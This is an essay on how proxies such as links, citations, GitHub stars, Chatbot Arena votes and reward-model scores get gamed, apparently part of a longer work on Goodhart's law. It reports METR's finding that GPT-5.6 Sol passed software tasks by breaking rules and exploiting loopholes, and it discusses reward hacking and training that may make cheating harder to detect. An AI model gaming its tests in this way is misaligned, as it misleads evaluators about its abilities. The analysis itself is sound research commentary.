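A search engine that knows what manipulation costs can allow for it in advance. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The Contestant sees the rule and may change some features, at a cost, before the Jury applies it. The Jury wants to accept those who deserved it before the changes. The paper gives the example of a school that notices that pupils from homes with many books do well, and starts using the number of books to decide whom to admit.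 Parents can respond by filling an attic with unread books.

Suppose a page is good if it has more than 100 honest links, a false link costs $1, and a place on the first page of results is worth $50. If the search engine requires more than 100 links, the owner of a page with only 60 honest links will buy the other 41. If it requires 150, buying the missing links is worthwhile only for owners of pages with more than 100 honest links, so all the good pages get in and no others do.

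Hardt and colleagues show that the Jury can compute a nearly optimal rule efficiently when costs have a simple form, as in the example of the books. With general costs, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. They tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It was more accurate than a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and they had estimated the costs wrongly.

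In the link example, a good page with 120 honest links now has to buy 30 more. An owner who refuses, or doesn't know the rule, loses the high ranking. The rule also fails when a high ranking is worth more to some owners than to others. If a high ranking is worth $500 to an online pharmacy and nothing to a fan site, a pharmacy with no honest links will buy 150, while a fan site with 140 won't buy the 10 more it needs. Raising the requirement to 600 would stop the bad pharmacies, but it would also exclude nearly every fan site.

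*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies a Contestant who must estimate a secret rule from examples, which is much closer to the position of a website owner. A bad estimate can hurt a good page. If the owner with 120 honest links wrongly thinks the requirement is 140 and buys 20, they waste their money.

### When seeking links makes a page better

In that game, every change counts as gaming. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) also allows for effort that the evaluator wants to encourage. In its example, a teacher sees only a student's test and homework scores. The student can study, which raises both scores, or cheat on the test, or look up the homework answers online.

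They prove that the evaluator can get the desired effort if and only if the agent can't shift some of it to other actions and come out ahead on the measured features. If at least one reasonable rule works, so does a simple weighted sum of the features.

When links are the only feature measured, an owner seeking links will improve the page only if doing so earns more links per hour than anything else they could do. Improving the page was probably the fastest way to earn links for many fan sites in 2000, but not for anyone willing to use a program that posted comment spam.

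A second feature can help. Suppose that a search engine also counts visitors who come back, and that an hour of work has these effects:

| An hour spent on | Links | Return visits |
|---|---|---|
| Improving the page | 2 | 2 |
| Making false links | 3 | 0 |
| Faking visits | 0 | 3 |

If only links count, making false links scores 3 and improving the page scores 2. If both features have equal weight, improving the page still scores 2, but faking either feature scores only 1.5. Kleinberg and Raghavan make the same point about restaurants on a review site. An owner can pay for good reviews or pay people to check in, but better food raises both ratings and visits.

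Suppose a program can make 50 false links in an hour. An owner who spends 4% of the hour on links and the rest on faking visits gets 2 links and 2.88 visits, so no choice of weights makes improving the page the best use of time. If the owner can fake only 1.5 visits an hour, some weights do, but links have to count for less than 4% of the total. When false links are easy to make, a search engine therefore has to give less weight to all the links it can't tell apart from them, including honest ones.

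Improvement can also become the better choice over time. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes a version of the model by Harris and colleagues that has several rounds. Real improvements carry over to later rounds, while gaming has to start again, so the evaluator can encourage a wider range of good behaviour. If an hour of improvement each month earns 2 lasting links, and an hour of gaming each month earns 5 that the search engine removes after a month, improvement is ahead by 6 links to 5 at the end of the third month. However, a link farm that escapes detection keeps its advantage.

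Braganza's model measures the value of effort aimed only at a proxy by the cosine of the angle between the proxy and the goal, which ranges from 1 to −1. At 60 degrees, effort aimed only at links helps readers half as much as the same effort aimed at quality. At 90 degrees it does not help them, and beyond that it harms them. The angle for links must depend on the subject, and was probably much smaller for a fan site than for an online casino.

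Even an owner who earns every link honestly is improving the page for people who can make links. A clear guide for elderly patients may help thousands of readers, but hardly any of them have a website from which to link to it. The easiest way for its owner to get more links may be to write something for webmasters instead.

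## The same failure in citations, software ratings and AI

None of these models depends on hyperlinks, so they should apply to any score that people use to choose between things. Five later cases show how closely other scores resemble inbound links.

| Case | Proxy | Target | Who can raise the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific citations | A scientist's citation count | The value of the scientist's work | Authors, editors and citation sellers |
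| GitHub stars | The number of stars on a software project | Software that is good and safe to use | Anyone with GitHub accounts |
| Chatbot leaderboard | A score based on visitors' votes | How useful a model is | The companies that build the models |
| AI training | A score from a reward model | Answers that people would judge to be good | The training process |
| AI answers to searches | The features that get a page chosen as a source | Accurate and useful sources | Owners of web pages |

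### Citations

Link analysis took its method from citation analysis, which has since had much the same trouble. Fire and Guestrin (2018), in *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics*, analysed over 120 million papers. The number published each year rose from about 174,000 in 1950 to over 7 million in 2014. Papers got shorter, author lists and reference lists got longer, and scientists cited themselves more.

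Three scientists who write one paper each can triple their publication counts by putting all three names on every paper. Longer reference lists also inflate citation counts, because every reference in one paper is a citation for another.

Fire and Guestrin take these trends as evidence of Goodhart's law, but other causes could explain many of them. Some projects need hundreds of scientists, and a field with more papers has more to cite. In the journal *Cell*, one of their examples, about 80% of the papers in 2016 had at least one author who had published there before, compared with less than 40% in 1980. Longer author lists alone could produce such a change. If each author has a 10% chance of having published in the journal before, a paper with five authors has a 41% chance of including at least one who has, and a paper with 15 has a 79% chance.

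The trends also matter more for comparing decades than for comparing two scientists of the same age in the same field. They show that citations became more plentiful, but not that well-cited scientists became less likely to be good.

Scientists tend to cite people they know, much as webloggers linked to their friends. *Where Do Your Citations Come From?* (Alam, 2026) presents a free tool that separates these citations from the rest. One score counts only citations from outside a scientist's circle, which by default includes co-authors, their co-authors, and colleagues at the same institution. A second score gives partial credit for citations from inside the circle, and the gap between the two shows how much the total depends on that circle. Alam set the partial weights by judgment and says that nobody should use either score for hiring. That seems right, because in a small field the circle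 may include nearly everyone able to judge the work.

Deliberate manipulation is easier to demonstrate. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, studied Google's free index of academic writing. They surveyed faculty at ten top universities, and most of those who replied said that they considered citations when evaluating scientists. Over 60% of this group got the numbers mainly from Google Scholar. (Only 574 of more than 30,000 people replied, so the percentages are rough.)

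The researchers then had ChatGPT write 20 papers about fake news under the name of an invented scientist at an invented university. The papers cited only the scientist's own work, including some papers that didn't exist. After the researchers uploaded them to three sites for unreviewed papers, Google Scholar credited the scientist with 380 citations, the total if each of the 20 papers cites the other 19. That made the scientist the 36th most cited person on Google Scholar for the topic "Fake News". One of the three sites deleted the papers after two weeks, but Google Scholar kept counting their citations.

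*Manipulating Google Scholar Citations and Google Scholar Metrics* (Delgado López-Cózar, 2012) describes an experiment in which fake papers on a university website, working like a link farm, raised one author's citation count from 862 to 1,297. Google Scholar still used a plain count of citations over a decade after Google's web search had stopped relying on a plain count of links.

Ibrahim and colleagues also bought 50 citations for their invented scientist from a company that advertised a "citations booster". The citations came from five papers, four of them in the same special issue of a journal that mostly published chemistry. In two of the five, the main text mentioned none of the works in the reference list. The purchase shows that citations are for sale, but not how many scientists buy them.

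A more selective index removes most of the suspicious citations. The researchers picked five real authors with very odd records and matched each with a similar scientist. They looked up each author's best year in Scopus, which covers only journals that an independent board has approved. The suspicious authors had on average 96% fewer citations there than in Google Scholar, and the matched scientists had 43% fewer. Scopus therefore works a little like TrustRank and has a similar drawback, since many of the citations the matched scientists lost were presumably honest.

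Ibrahim and colleagues propose another check, the c²-index, the largest number n such that n papers each cite the scientist at least n times. The five suspicious authors scored between 23 and 45, while the highest score in a random sample of 900 was 25. Some Nobel laureates also score over 40 because people often cite many of their papers together. To correct for this, the researchers multiply the index by the share of the scientist's citations that come from those n papers. No laureate then scores above 2, but 485 scientists in a large database score 5 or more. Four scientists from known scandals also scored above 5.

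The index would probably stop working if universities relied on it, because sellers could spread their citations across more papers. Suppose a seller has 45 customers and cites each one 45 times in each of 45 papers, using different papers for each customer, or 2,025 in all. Every customer then has 2,025 citations and a c²-index of 45. If the seller instead cites every customer once in each of the same 2,025 papers, every customer still has 2,025 citations, but the index falls to 1.

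Sellers also have a large supply of papers. According to *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, more than 400,000 papers from the past 20 years are suspected products of paper mills, companies that fabricate research for paying customers. The mills often cite their own papers.

This case is more like links than any of the others. But a search engine has to compare millions of pages in a fraction of a second, whereas a hiring committee with six candidates can read their papers. The committee uses the proxy to save time, and could measure something much closer to the target if it wanted to.

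### Stars on GitHub

GitHub is the main website where programmers share code. Users can star a project to bookmark it or to show that they like it, and many people check its star count before deciding whether to use the software. Even honest stars correlate only moderately with how much people use a project.

He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched for fake ones among 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024. Sellers can disguise their accounts, but they have to deliver the stars by the date they promised. Their accounts are therefore either new ones that they use once and abandon, or older ones that they use together again and again. The researchers' program, StarScout, looked for both patterns:

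- An account matched the first if it had starred one project and done at most one other thing there on the same day.
- A group matched the second if it had at least 50 accounts and 10 projects, and each project had received stars from at least half of the accounts within 30 days.

The researchers found 1.06 million suspected fake stars with the first pattern and 4.93 million with the second. Some of these were on popular projects that had probably not paid for them, because sellers' accounts also star well-known projects to look normal. (People running link schemes may have linked to universities for the same reason.) So the researchers kept only projects with a sudden burst of suspected fakes that made up a large part of their stars. This left 18,617 projects, with 3.81 million suspected fake stars from about 301,000 accounts.

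StarScout found 81% of the projects in a malware campaign that other investigators had already exposed. By January 2025, 90% of the projects it flagged had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample of projects with at least 50 stars. That is good evidence that something was wrong with most of them. But GitHub may have removed many because they contained malware, so it is weaker evidence that StarScout was right about the more respectable projects.

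Fake stars were a small fraction of all stars, but fake star campaigns were common among projects that looked popular. One in six of the projects that gained at least 50 stars in July 2024 had one. Most of the flagged projects seem to have been malware posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency tools, and 84% were active for less than ten days. One project that stole cryptocurrency had 111 stars, of which at least 109 were probably fake.

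He and colleagues also tested whether fake stars attract real ones, as a high ranking had attracted links. In their statistical model, a project that gets twice as many real stars in one month gets about 29% more real stars in the next, while one that gets twice as many fake stars gets only about 5% more. After two months the association turns slightly negative, and a project with twice as many fake stars in its history gains about 3% fewer real ones. This is only a correlation, and owners who buy stars may also neglect their software.

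Still, the loop appears to be much weaker than it was for links. A false link could move a page up in Google's results and automatically bring it visitors, while a fake star mostly changes a number on the project's page. Someone who opens the project can also see whether other programmers report problems or contribute code. GitHub does have a page of trending projects, but only 78 of the 18,617 flagged projects appeared in the researchers' records of that page, which covered five programming languages.

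Some people will still buy GitHub stars even when they do little to promote a project. A thief needs only a few victims before GitHub deletes the project, and a start-up may want the stars to impress an investor who never tries the software.

Hao He and colleagues suggest that GitHub give more weight to stars from established users, or from people who actually use the code. Brin and Page made the same kind of change when they replaced the plain link count with PageRank. With this weighting, a new account's star would count for almost nothing, but people would have a reason to buy established accounts.

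### The Chatbot Arena leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website, launched in 2023, that ranks the language models behind AI chatbots. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The site's operators, now called LMArena, turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that one AI model's chance of beating another depends on the difference between their scores. As in Landau's chess scoring, beating a strong opponent counts for more than beating a weak one. On the usual scale, an AI model with a 17-point lead over another is expected to win 52% of the votes between them, and one with a 100-point lead is expected to win 64%.

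*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of these contests and found that some companies tested many private versions of a model on the site and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025.

Picking the best of several scores exaggerates quality even when every vote is sincere. If all the versions are equally good and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the top score will on average be 6 points too high with two versions, 15 with ten, and about 20 with 27. This is regressional failure, and the company controls its size by choosing how many versions to enter.

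The researchers tried it themselves by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The operators' reply, LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, points out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference in their scores is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from that noise. In an earlier reply, the operators said that they publish only the score of the model a company releases. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that this reply did not address the question of choosing the best of many models.

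How much companies gained is uncertain. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but their paper gives conflicting results. One passage reports about 100 points from testing ten versions, and another reports about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena objected that such numbers depend entirely on how much variation the researchers assumed. A technical critique, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation didn't use the Bradley–Terry model. LMArena estimates that testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes. That would fit a random error of about 5 points instead of 10, so the two sides disagree largely about how much scores vary.

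The bias also fades as the chosen model collects more votes after its release. If it had 2,000 votes when the company picked it and then gets 2,000 more, the bias halves. LMArena said it would mark a score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes, if the company had tested more than ten versions at once.

More votes won't remove a real difference between versions. LMArena regards this as a benefit, because testing helps companies find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that it instead selects the model best at pleasing Arena's visitors. They trained a model on different mixtures of data. When they raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result isn't evidence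 about human votes. It's still a reason for concern, because ArenaHard scores correlate closely with Arena scores.

Large companies also received more of the data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google's models got 19.2% of it and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 models whose weights anyone can download got a combined 29.7%. They list another 8.9% separately for 41 fully open-source models. Their total for open models is therefore 38.6%, close to the 40.9% that LMArena gave when it disputed their figures.

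Neither side is neutral, since several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which builds competing models, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena says that a policy it published in March 2024 let any company test as many versions as the system had room for. Singh and colleagues saw no private tests by academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers had known about the option.

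Link spammers had to create false votes, but here the published score could be too high even if every vote was honest. This failure is also much easier to repair. Google could not make millions of site owners disclose their links, but LMArena could publish every score or allow each company only three private versions at a time, as Singh and colleagues recommend.

### Reward models

Companies that train chatbots want answers that people like, but people can't read the millions of answers that a model writes during training. So the companies ask people to compare a limited number of answers, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model can score any answer, and training adjusts the chatbot to get higher scores.

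Reward models vary a lot in how well they predict preferences. *Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2024) compares ten of them on pairs of answers. On a mixed set, the best model ranked 80% of the pairs correctly and the worst 46%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had used GPT-4 to relabel the pairs, so the figures partly measure agreement with another AI model.

The best-known experiment on what happens next is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. Human ratings were too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, used the smaller models to select answers, and measured how the large model's scores for those answers changed.

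In one method, best-of-n, a language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks the one with the highest score. This is very like a search engine that picks one page out of n. True quality followed this formula:

R = d × (α − β × d)

R is the improvement in true quality over an answer picked at random, and d is how far selection has moved the answers from what the language model would normally write. The distance d grows slowly with n, according to d² = log n − (n − 1)/n, where log is the natural logarithm. The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model. The first term raises quality and the second lowers it, so quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β.

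With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula gives these results.

| Answers to choose from (n) | d | Improvement in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 60,000 answers is then about as good as choosing from four, even though the reward model scores the chosen answer much higher. The researchers settled on the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards.

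Quality also rose and then fell under reinforcement learning, which gradually changes the language model itself so that it gives high-scoring answers more often. Independent, normally distributed noise can't cause such a fall, so the reward model must have had some other flaw. Larger reward models and more training comparisons led to better answers. A penalty for moving too far from the original language model had about the same effect as stopping training early.

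These experiments date from 2022 and used versions of GPT-3, so the exact numbers don't apply to current systems. The "true quality" was also a score from another reward model, which presumably had faults too. If people had rated the answers, the fall might have begun earlier or later.

### A model that cheated on its test

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol using a set of software tasks. METR's usual measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The proxy is whether the model passes each task's scoring, and the target is whether it can do the work.

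Sol often passed by breaking the rules or using loopholes, and METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. R&D World reports three estimates of Sol's time horizon: about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's normal rule; over 270 hours if it counts as success; and 71 hours if those attempts are left out. The margin of error for the last estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

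The estimates are so far apart partly because the test has few long tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that leaving out the cheating removed data from some of the most informative tasks.

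The lowest figure could be too low, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. The highest gives Sol credit for work that nobody saw it do. METR nevertheless thought that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. (OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication, though the post hardly flatters the company.)

These numbers don't show why Sol cheated. A plausible reason is that its training included automatically scored tasks, where an unnoticed shortcut earns the same reward as a real solution. If so, training taught the model something like keyword stuffing.

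### Pages written for AI answers

Some search engines and chatbots now answer questions directly. They typically retrieve web pages, write an answer based on them and cite a few as sources. Site owners want to be cited, so they have a reason to write pages that these systems are likely to choose.

Links can still matter at the first step. If the system gets its pages from a search engine that uses links, a page with too few links may never reach the model that writes the answer. At the second step, the model reads the text, which the owner controls completely, so Henzinger's objection to ranking by content applies again. Repeating "car" a thousand times is unlikely to work, though. An owner would do better to copy the wording of common questions and answer them confidently, whether or not the answers are right.

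It is unclear how much links count once a page has reached the second step. A correlation between links and citations in AI answers could simply reflect a site's fame. A better test would be to change the links to some pages and the text of others, then compare how often the system cited them before and after.

A bad source may also do more harm in an AI answer than in a list of search results. A searcher can skip a dubious site in a list, but a claim from that site looks much like any other sentence in an answer.

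### Who does the optimizing

The search engine chose links as its measure, and many outsiders responded to it, each for their own reasons. People who buy citations and stars are also outsiders, as are the owners of pages written for AI answers. On Chatbot Arena, only a few companies respond to the measure.

In AI training, the optimizer is the training process itself rather than an outsider, and it changes the scored system only to raise the score. The division between structural divergence and deliberate manipulation doesn't fit this case well. A training algorithm has no intent to deceive, yet it can search for weaknesses in a reward model more thoroughly than any spammer searched for them in PageRank. The rough test for an honest link doesn't help either, because none of the changes from this training would exist without the score.

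Deterrence also works differently for AI models. J.C. Penney had a reputation to lose, and other shops could learn from its punishment. A developer can subtract points when it catches a model cheating, but undetected cheating still earns the full reward. Training could therefore make cheating harder to detect instead of less common.

A developer has far more control over training than Google has over the web. It can stop training at any time, or ask people to rate the model's latest answers and use those ratings to improve the reward model. But to stop at the right moment, it needs to know when true quality has begun to fall, and it can't tell from the reward model's score, which will still be rising.

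A repair also takes longer to work in AI than in search. Google could push Penney's pages down within hours because the ranking was separate from the pages. Correcting a reward model doesn't change a chatbot that has already learned from the old one, so the developer has to train the chatbot again.
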